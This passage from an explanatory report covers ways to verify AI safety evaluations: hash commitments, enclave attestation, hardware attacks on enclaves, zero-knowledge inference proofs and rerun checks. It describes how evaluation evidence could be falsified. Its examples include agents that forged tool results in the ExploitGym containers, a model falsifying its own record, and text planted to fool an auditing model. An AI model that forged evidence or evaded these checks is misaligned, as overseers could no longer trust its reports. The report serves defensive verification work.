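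With such hashes, readers could have seen on the day of the announcement that Meta's leaderboard entry and its downloadable Llama 4 Maverick were different models, if Meta had reported both hashes truthfully. But a hash can't show how much two models differ. A company may store the same model at several levels of precision for different chips, and each file will have its own hash. A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing the hash of its weights, so the published identity should also cover the prompt and safeguards. Until the escrow opens, outsiders also need other proof that the servers are running the hashed file.

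Escrow creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. To reduce this risk, a developer could encrypt the copy and divide the key among several custodians, or keep the weights itself and regularly prove that it still has them. *Proof of retention* considers such proofs a small addition for Anthropic, which already keeps its old models, but notes that the company may later find it hard to show that the stored files are the ones it deployed. Posting a first proof at deployment would help to show this.

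A check years later cannot stop an unsafe release. It might deter a developer from misreporting tests that anyone can eventually repeat, as long as the tasks and harness are also preserved. It would also help investigators who need to query a model that the developer has since deactivated, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

### False entries and unlogged runs

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since a given time, but not that the record was originally true or that no unlogged run took place elsewhere.

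A developer can give the model a hidden instruction, delete it from the transcript and log the result immediately, and every later check will succeed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals the record of an agent's run with a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log, which none of the eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools in the paper's survey did. The system detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but the paper is explicit that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record that no later check will reveal. The system also captured only about 65% of the evidence that ten test scenarios called for, although it caught every expected call to a model or tool. When its local storage fills up, it drops events to avoid interrupting the agent. The paper points to a complementary design in which outside services sign receipts for the requests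 they receive, so that the agent's operator is no longer the only source of evidence.

Unlogged runs are harder to rule out. A developer with spare computers can start ten copies of run 412 at once, log the one it prefers and delete the rest. Sequence numbers don't help, because the log shows a single run with a start and an end. The evaluator could assign each run its own random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so that repeating the run should give the same text. But to confirm that the developer used the seed, somebody would have to repeat some of the computation or obtain a proof of it. A developer can also rehearse before it commits to anything, then choose the checkpoint or prompt that does best on tasks like the ones it expects. Rehearsal doesn't make a clean batch more likely if the model's behaviour stays the same.

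### What it costs

Hashing files and logging records take little computing time. A processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second would take about half an hour to hash a one-terabyte weights file. In a trial with 314 machines, NovaFabric's server accepted about 62 submissions a second. That is slow for a large company's daily traffic, but it would handle the records of 10,000 test runs in under three minutes.

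The changes to procedure take more work. Evaluators have to finish their tasks, harness and scoring rules before they see how the model behaves, but they often find faults only afterwards, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. The plan therefore has to allow amendments, each logged with its date and reason, and evaluators should report the scores from before and after each change.

Developers also need to plan for redaction, because removing one confidential line changes a transcript's hash. If the harness hashes each message separately, the developer can publish the transcript with the withheld message replaced by its hash. Readers can then confirm that the rest is unchanged, and an investigator can later check the withheld message against its hash.

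Evaluators seldom have time for all this once testing begins. When they have only a few days of access, they must prepare and commit to their plans beforehand.

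## Remote attestation: letting the hardware vouch for the test

A secure log can't show whether a developer's API is adding a hidden instruction or serving the wrong checkpoint. To detect these problems, an evaluator needs evidence of what the server was running during the test, which some chips can provide. These chips measure the software that starts on them and sign the measurement with a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. Remote attestation is the process of producing this signed measurement and checking it remotely.

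### How a server proves what it is running

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) divides the work among several roles. The attester is the machine whose software is being checked, here the developer's server. The verifier checks the evidence the attester produces. The relying party, perhaps an evaluator or a regulator, acts on the verifier's finding. The chip maker usually serves as endorser, vouching that its chips measure and sign correctly. Someone must also publish reference values, the hashes of the approved software.

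In the programming test, the procedure could run as follows:

1. When the server starts, code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it.
2. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the harness, the system prompt and the model's weights.
3. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the nonce with its private key.
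5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, compares the hashes with the reference values, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The relying party accepts the score or rejects it.

If the developer has added a line to the system prompt, the prompt's hash won't match the reference value. Without the signature, the developer could forge the report, and without the nonce it could reuse an old report after changing the software.

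The developer can also take its evidence to a verifier once and show the signed finding to several regulators. The verifier must then be someone other than the developer, or the regulators would still be relying on the developer's word.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for public agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. According to the paper, attestation can show that the approved model processed an unaltered application under the approved scoring rules, but not that the score was fair. Likewise, attestation of a safety test can't show that the tasks were well chosen.

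### Enclaves on processors and GPUs

Attestation would be of little use if the server's owner could change the program after the chip had measured it. The software therefore runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use small enclaves to protect cryptographic keys and to check users' fingerprints or faces. Newer enclaves on server processors, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory.

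Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, so the protection has to cover them too. In a paper with the security company Pattern Labs, Anthropic describes two ways to do this. The GPU can have its own enclave, or engineers can connect it to an enclave on the CPU.

Nvidia builds the protection into its H100 GPU. Users can switch it on without changing their software, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system behind it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers could instrument only one component, a module whose code is public, and had to make reasoned guesses about some of the others.

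Frontier models also need many GPUs working together, and enclaves did not support this in early 2025. Nvidia's newer Rubin system extends encryption across a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a safety benchmark in an enclave when the auditor and the developer do not trust each other:

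1. A fresh enclave starts from public software, creates a pair of encryption keys, and signs an attestation that includes the public key.
2. The auditor and the developer each check the attestation.
3. The developer encrypts its model for that enclave and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and the questions.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test code and the model from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
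5. The enclave publishes one overall result, with a signed attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and questions, in a public log.
6. The enclave shuts down.

An enclave hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside testing needs both protections, since a test set loses its value if the developer learns what is in it. An enclave would also let the auditor reuse the same tasks on the next checkpoint, which API testing does not.

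The developer controls the machine's network connection, so it could still try to hide a bad result by keeping it from reaching the log. But each new enclave has new keys, so the auditor has to resend the questions for every run and can count the runs.

A published score belongs to a model file with a particular hash, so users need to know that they are getting that file. In the last stage of the design, the developer also serves the model from an enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. Answers from a model that the developer runs internally, outside any enclave, would have no such attestation.

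The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers).

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
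|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because the team had to rent a machine with eight cores and could use only four of them for the enclave. Most of the slowdown came from running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, writing a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with about 83 minutes on the GPU.

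The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its detailed figures show that this ratio is for the four-core machine without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

The model scored lower on MMLU in the enclave mostly because it was compressed and could read less text at once. The attested score was therefore accurate for a weaker model than the one a developer would normally deploy. The enclave can attest that it made the compressed file from the original, but that doesn't mean the two behave alike.

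### Gemini in an enclave on Google's cloud

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, software that lets two organisations run a computation on data they keep secret from each other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes OpenMined's first trial of an enclave for AI evaluation, run on an H100 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public, so the trial put neither side's secrets at risk.

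The first test with real secrets came in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that two groups tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

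*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google had previously protected evaluators' prompts through contracts and by not logging them. An enclave adds a technical barrier, so a careless or curious employee can't simply open a file. But Google owned the cloud the enclave ran on, so the evaluators still had to trust Google not to tamper with its own machines.

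Other groups are working on similar tests. CAISI is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed an enclave in which an auditor could record and steer a model's internal activity while the weights stay inside. Tinfoil (2026), which supplied the enclave platform, explains that the design also restricts and monitors what the auditor can take out. Such an enclave could give evaluators some of the white-box access that developers now refuse for fear of theft.

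### An auditor in a box

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A 2026 proposal for an "auditor in a box" would have an open language model read confidential records inside an enclave and release only what both sides have agreed on. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also explores using a model as a neutral third party.

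The two sides first sign a plan that lists the records, every prompt and piece of code, and the permitted outputs. The developer then encrypts the records for the enclave. The question might be, for example, whether the developer trained a model on that model's chain of thought. Ordinary code can limit the enclave's output to a yes or a no, so a weekly check would reveal at most 52 bits a year, however many records the model answering the question had read.

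The model in the enclave may wrongly report a violation. The developer can then appeal by submitting a small correction to the records, or a further question whose answer would clear the developer, and the enclave runs the check again. A developer could abuse this by appealing repeatedly until one appeal succeeded. The enclave therefore writes every appeal to a public ledger, where a long series of rejected appeals would look suspicious.

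Because the model is open, the developer can also run a private copy, search for text that makes it give the wrong answer, and plant that text in the records. One defence is to pick one of several models at random for each check. Text that fools only one of five models would work 20% of the time, and its chance of working in four weekly checks in a row is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. Random choice doesn't help if the developer finds text that fools all five.

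A more basic limit is that the model reads only what the developer gives it. The proposal relies on an embedded evaluator to find the right records, connect them to the enclave, and return regularly to check that the connection still leads to the systems the company really uses. Even then, the enclave's analysis would include any false entries that an agent or employee had already put into those records.

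The proposal has a prototype that runs in a real enclave. Visitors can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, so the prototype demonstrates the procedure but does not yet protect that data.

### Trusting the chip maker and its keys

Evidence from an enclave depends on four premises: the chip maker is honest, its keys are safe, the attested code does what people say it does, and nobody has physically tampered with the machine. Even if each premise had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only an 81% chance that all four held.

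Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. An evaluator can therefore rely on Intel, AMD or Nvidia instead of the developer. A chip maker could help a developer cheat by certifying a key that belongs to no genuine chip, but it would risk losing the trust of every other customer that uses its enclaves. Trusting the chip maker is probably the safest of the four premises, as long as the chip maker and the developer are separate companies.

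The AI developer and the chip maker are not always separate. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses a specially secured version in Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data. If Google tested a model on those chips, it would be vouching for its own hardware. The Gemini pilot, however, ran on an Nvidia GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. Suppose each of *k* makers' enclaves has an independent chance *p* of being broken. A false result gets past a reader who requires all the attestations to agree only if every enclave is broken, which has a chance of

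*p*^*k*

But a single broken enclave can leak the weights or the questions, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With two makers and a *p* of 10%, the chance of a false result falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19%. Developers may therefore resist the arrangement evaluators would prefer.

Attackers can also extract keys without the chip maker's help. In August 2024 a researcher claimed to have extracted a root key from SGX, Intel's older type of enclave. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to the machines, which lacked the latest fixes and had the wrong settings. The attestation covers the firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware), so an evaluator can guard against outdated machines by having the verifier reject old versions.

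An enclave depends partly on components controlled by companies that its design treats as untrusted. *Fabricked* (2026) explains that AMD lets the motherboard's manufacturer program much of the interconnect, which carries data between parts of the machine. A secure processor checks the initial settings before the enclave can start. If that check misses a harmful setting, the enclave may start on a machine that cannot protect it.

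### What the attested code does

A matching hash proves which software the chip loaded, but someone still has to check what that software does. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the enclave's code and build instructions, so that anyone can read the code, build it and confirm that the result matches the attested hash.

Reading the code carefully takes a lot of time. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed the security of Private AI Compute, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, and their work did not cover the underlying AMD enclave platform. An evaluator with less than a week of access can't do a comparable review during a test. Evaluators could review one harness thoroughly and use it for many tests, but each update changes the hash, and someone has to review the changes.

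The chip also measures the software only at startup. If an agent later exploits a bug in the harness and takes control of it, the verifier still sees the approved measurement. An agent that forged tool results inside an enclave, as the ExploitGym agents did in their containers, would produce a false transcript with a valid attestation. The sandbox in *Attestable Audits* is meant to prevent this, but it is also software and may have bugs.

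### When the developer owns the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves. Each attack used a small device, called an interposer, placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with older memory (DDR4) | Under €50 | The protection of data in the enclave's memory |
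| WireTap | Intel servers with older memory (DDR4) | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation, by extracting a signing key |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with newer memory (DDR5) | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation and, through it, checks on Nvidia GPUs; secret keys inside AMD enclaves |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, warns that a data centre maintenance worker could carry it out without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment for WireTap can come from second-hand electronics.

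In *TEE.fail*, the same team from Georgia Tech and Purdue (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) took a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign a report about any software on any computer. They also ran GPU work with no protection and passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different machine. Earlier researchers had estimated that this kind of equipment cost about $170,000, which made such attacks seem impractical for most people.

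The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM, according to *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia also treats physical attacks as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a change in how chips encrypt memory, which let an enclave protect up to a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told them that an update cannot correct this in existing processors.

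This position is defensible for a chip maker whose typical customer is a hospital or bank that rents a server. The customer worries about hackers and careless administrators, and can reasonably assume that the cloud company won't attach a device to its own motherboards. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator wants protection from the machine's owner, or from a developer whose cloud provider owns the machine and wants to keep the developer as a customer.

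A developer with one stolen key could run a weaker checkpoint on an ordinary server, add any hidden instruction, and sign a report that the approved model had run in an enclave. The evaluator's checks would all pass, and the chip maker, unaware of the theft, would have no reason to revoke the key.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from particular machines in places they trust. Birkholz and colleagues recommend something similar when physical access is a concern, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are now introducing checks on a machine's location. But if the test moves to the evaluator's premises, the evaluator could use the same attacks to steal the weights. A neutral data centre would be better, with a locked rack that neither side can open alone and cameras that both can watch.

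Enclaves are still useful on a developer's own premises, because many threats to the evidence don't involve physical tampering with the hardware. An engineer who loads the wrong checkpoint by mistake will get a hash that doesn't match. An employee who wants to edit a result would need access to the data centre as well as to the files. A model that tries to falsify its record can attack software but can't attach a device to a motherboard unless it gets a person to help. Physical attacks matter mainly when the company itself, or someone with access to its hardware, sets out to deceive.

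### Tools, web pages and other machines

A benchmark such as MMLU can run inside one enclave because the model only reads questions and writes answers. An agent also runs commands, opens web pages and sends requests to other computers, and the enclave that holds the model can't attest to what happens outside it.

| Part of an agent test | What attestation can establish | What it can't establish |
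|---|---|---|
| Virtual computer where the agent runs commands | Which software it started with, if it has its own enclave | What the agent has changed since then |
| Web page | What text reached the harness | Whether other visitors would have seen the same text |
| Search engine or other outside service | What the harness sent and received | Whether the service answered correctly |
| Other agents | Which model and software each one started with, if each has its own enclave | Whether they exchanged messages by a route that nobody recorded |

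In Birkholz and colleagues' design for a device with several parts, each part produces evidence about itself, and a lead attester collects this evidence and passes it to the verifier. An evaluator could treat an agent test the same way and put the virtual computer in a second enclave. This would cost much less than protecting the model, because the virtual computer usually doesn't need a GPU. The program that writes the transcript should run outside that enclave, where the agent can't reach it.

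The harness can also alter material on its way to the model, for instance by shortening a long web page. Bicakci's design for grant applications hashes each document twice, once as it arrives and again after software has removed hidden text. A harness could likewise hash web pages and command output before and after processing them. If a warning on a page never reached the model, an investigator with the original page could use the hashes to show that the harness had removed it.

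Evaluators could keep the whole test inside enclaves by cutting the agent off from the internet and giving it stored copies of web pages. They would then know much more precisely what the agent saw. But the agent may behave differently than it would on the live internet, and it may more easily tell that it is being tested.

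## Proving or repeating the model's computation

Attestation requires an evaluator to trust a chip that the developer or its cloud provider can physically access. The evaluator could instead check the arithmetic that a language model uses to calculate each token from its weights and the text so far. The weights, the text and the rule for choosing a token determine a single correct token, regardless of who owns the machine.

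There are two ways to check that a model produced a given output. The developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation was correct without revealing the weights. Alternatively, someone the evaluator trusts can repeat part of the calculation and compare the results.

### Checking a multiplication with random numbers

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A checker can test a claimed product with far less work than it takes to calculate one. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where

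- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51)

The last number should be 50. To test the claim, the checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies *B* by them. The first row gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and the second gives 38. Multiplying *A* by 28 and 38 gives 104 and 236. If the developer's claim were true, multiplying *C* by 2 and 3 would give the same pair, but it gives 104 and 239.

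The checker would have missed this error only if the second random number had been zero. If the checker picks each number from *p* possibilities, and does the arithmetic in a suitable number system of that size, the chance of missing an error is at most

1/*p*

The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. The developer has to state *C* before it learns the random numbers, because otherwise it could choose a wrong *C* that passes.

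### From a random check to a zero-knowledge proof

In this example the checker sees both matrices. In a real model, one of them contains the secret weights, so a proof system has to let the developer answer random challenges about numbers that the evaluator never sees. In outline:

1. The developer encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them.
2. It runs the model and records a trace of the calculation, including every multiplication and rounding.
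3. It commits to the trace.
4. It hashes the commitments to get the random challenges, so it can't choose convenient ones.
5. It answers the challenges, using extra random numbers to hide the weights.
6. The evaluator checks the answers against the commitment, the input and the output.

The encoding in step 1 makes small changes easy to find. Suppose that any two different sets of weights, once encoded, differ in at least half of their positions. If a developer secretly changes a single weight, a check of *t* random positions will miss the change with a chance of at most

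(1/2)^*t*

With 128 positions, the chance is about 3 in 10^39. It has to be extremely small because a forger can change the trace slightly and hash it again, as many times as its computers allow, to try to get easier challenges.

Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK. Unlike an enclave's report, it doesn't depend on who built or owns the computer. Even if a developer tampers with its own chips, a wrong calculation won't yield a valid proof.

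### Progress since 2024

In 2024, South and colleagues proposed attaching such proofs to benchmark scores, but they could do so only for small models. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a calculation by GPT-2, a model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* can prove the entire computation of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. Another system needed 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

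Larger models need more memory as well as more time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a way to split large parts of the calculation into segments, prove each segment and merge the proofs into one. The design can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the final proof stays the same size however large the model is.

Speed remained the main problem. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that such proofs were still thousands of times slower than running the model. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) report, however, considered real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. In August, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and a system that handles up to 16,000 tokens on a single H100 GPU.

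Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The team, which included researchers from EPFL and MIT, tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the downloadable 400-billion-parameter model at the centre of the leaderboard dispute. The most detailed press account, 孙's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier open-source system that had produced proofs for the same model.

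| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | One H100, a data centre GPU |
| Time to prove 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | About 9 seconds, in batches |
| Size of a proof | 93.6 GB | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

The hardware and the proving tasks differed, so the table overstates the gain from better methods. Even so, an evaluator could not realistically have used VerInf on a whole test, while FlashProve makes this feasible for some tests.

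Part of the speed comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many specialised parts, called experts. About 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters are active for any one token, and FlashProve's work grows with the active number rather than the total. The proof also confirms that each token went to the right experts, without revealing which ones.

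### What one proof covers

Most reports of FlashProve give its speed as 110 tokens a second. That figure counts every token in the text that the prover processed, including the prompt. In the main test, each request filled a window of 1,024 tokens, and the proof established only the single token that came after the prompt. 孙 reports that a batch of 24 such requests took about 223 seconds, so the calculation is

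24 × 1,024 / 223 ≈ 110

In those 223 seconds the team confirmed 24 output tokens, or about one every nine seconds.

In another test, the proof covered every token of the reply and took no measurably longer. The prover has to trace the calculation for the whole window anyway, so confirming more tokens adds little work. Counting only reply tokens, the proofs covered about 39 a second, which implies replies of roughly 360 tokens. That speed is the better figure for an evaluator who wants to confirm everything the model wrote.

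Speed also depends on batching. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports about 17 tokens a second for one request at a time and 123 for a batch of 64, though the larger batch was unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists three restrictions on the proofs. One is that the window can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face produced transcripts millions of tokens long. An evaluator can't get around the limit by splitting a long transcript into pieces, because each token depends on all the text before it.

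FlashProve also proves calculations in whole numbers, while servers normally use floating-point numbers, which are similar to decimals with a fixed number of digits. It converted public 4-bit weights into a whole-number version of Maverick. The two versions will sometimes choose different tokens, so if a company serves the floating-point version, a proof about the whole-number version is only indirect evidence about the model customers use. The company could avoid this by serving customers the whole-number version.

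The remaining restriction is that FlashProve covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. Commercial services usually pick tokens at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of its ordinary runs may never do so under greedy decoding, because the shortcut is never its most likely choice. A test under greedy decoding would then miss the misbehaviour even though every proof was valid.

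The evaluator also has to trust the software that checks the proofs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Claude helped to build FlashProve and that, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security properties in the proof-checking language Lean. FlashProve has two checking programs, a slow one written in Lean and a fast one for everyday use, which agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code.

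The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. An evaluator can mostly ignore this, since a faulty proof should fail the check. The risk is greater for the developer, because a fault in the program could reveal information about the weights.

### The cost of proving ten million tokens

Suppose an evaluator tests Maverick with short questions and wants proof of the whole 10-million-token test. If that total includes the prompts, the test consists of about 9,800 full windows. If it counts only the model's replies, at about 360 tokens each, there are about 27,500 windows. The table assumes an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

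| | 10 million tokens, including prompts | 10 million reply tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time on one H100 | 25 hours | 71 hours |
| Cost of proving | About $76 | About $213 |
| Total size of the proofs | 183 GB | 517 GB |
| Checking time, one proof at a time | 46 hours | 130 hours |

The developer must also spend about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which can then be used for about 16 million requests. Checking could be faster if 24 processor threads each worked on a different proof. A single thread takes about 21 seconds per proof, so 24 could finish the first test in about two and a half hours, if the machine has enough memory.

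These costs are low compared with the salaries of the people who run an evaluation. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, but running the model costs very little. The ratio compares proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text and a GPU can process many tokens at once. At 72 to 94 times the prover's speed, one H100 would read all 10 million tokens in about 16 to 21 minutes. Writing new text is slower because the model produces one token at a time, so the ratio would probably be lower for a test with long replies.

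For a frontier model with ten times as many active parameters as Maverick, proving 10 million reply tokens would cost about $2,000 if the work kept growing in proportion. Longer runs are a bigger problem because a model compares each token with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A run of 100,000 tokens is only 98 times as long as a run of 1,024 but involves about 9,500 times as many comparisons. The costs in the table therefore can't be scaled up to agent runs, even if FlashProve's developers lift its length limit.

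An evaluator can sometimes ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. The developer could first commit to all its answers, and the evaluator would then pick 300 requests at random and ask for proofs of those. As with altered transcripts, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a developer that has changed one answer in 100. Generating the proofs would take about 46 minutes on one H100. To verify a claim that the model never does something, the evaluator would still need nearly all the proofs.

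Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use sampling within a single answer. The provider commits to the trace of the calculation and opens only a few randomly chosen entries. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes but gives a weaker guarantee, because the opened entries may miss a small change to the trace. The method suits an auditor who can repeat the check many times on a provider that would lose a lot if caught once.

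### Why honest reruns give different answers

An evaluator who can get a trusted party to rerun the model doesn't need a proof. The trusted party runs the same weights on the recorded input and compares the output with the transcript. However, two runs often produce different outputs even when both were done honestly.

Repeating a model's computation can give a different result because floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, and they may add numbers in a different order depending on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together.

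The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can lead two machines to pick different tokens. From then on, the two runs are working from different text. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

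They traced most of the variation to the number of requests the server was handling at once. When they rewrote the GPU routines so that this number no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. An evaluator could accept that slowdown in a safety test to compare outputs exactly. But both sides would need the same type of chip and the same software, and a developer may not want to run its service more slowly just to match the test.

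### Comparing reruns that almost match

Other methods accept small differences and try to distinguish them from differences caused by dishonesty. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the largest activations along with its text. A checker runs the claimed model over the same text and compares the two fingerprints. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint changes only a little when the activations change a little, so the checker can set a tolerance.

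In the team's tests, *TOPLOC* caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker used different types of GPU. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 81 MB for 10 million tokens, compared with over 180 GB for FlashProve's proofs. Checking is also much faster than the original run, because the checker only has to read the text.

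The fingerprint shows only that someone ran the claimed model over the text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could have another model write a harmless transcript, or have an employee edit one, and then run the claimed model over the result to get matching activations. This is a serious gap for an evaluator worried about forged transcripts, but a minor one for a customer worried about cheap substitutes, since the provider would still have to pay for some use of the real model.

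The checker has to confirm how the model chose each token. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) does this by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" a probability of 40%, and the rule is to choose "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.35, the model must answer "yes". A checker that calculates 59.99% because of rounding errors will also get "yes". The two would disagree only if the random number fell between 0.5999 and 0.6, which happens about once in 10,000 tokens.

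Without a shared seed, a developer could replace "yes" with "no" and attribute the answer to chance. A shared seed lets the checker detect the swap, because the random number generated from the seed would be far from the boundary between the two tokens. The method therefore measures how far each token is from the one the checker would have chosen. The seed is the only extra data it needs from the developer.

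After 300 output tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could tell a 4-bit version of a model from the original, rating a random 4-bit sample as more suspicious than a random original sample over 99.9% of the time. A second version of the method, which also compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens. Because the checker can run the model, both versions did much better than statistical tests that compare only wording, which often missed quantization.

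| Method | What the developer provides | Main cost | Could the developer substitute text written by something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rerun | Input, output, settings and any seed | Slower running, matching hardware and software | No |
| TOPLOC | The same, plus a fingerprint | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Yes |
| DiFR, comparing tokens | Input, output, settings and seed | No extra data apart from the seed | Only in rare cases where two tokens are almost tied |

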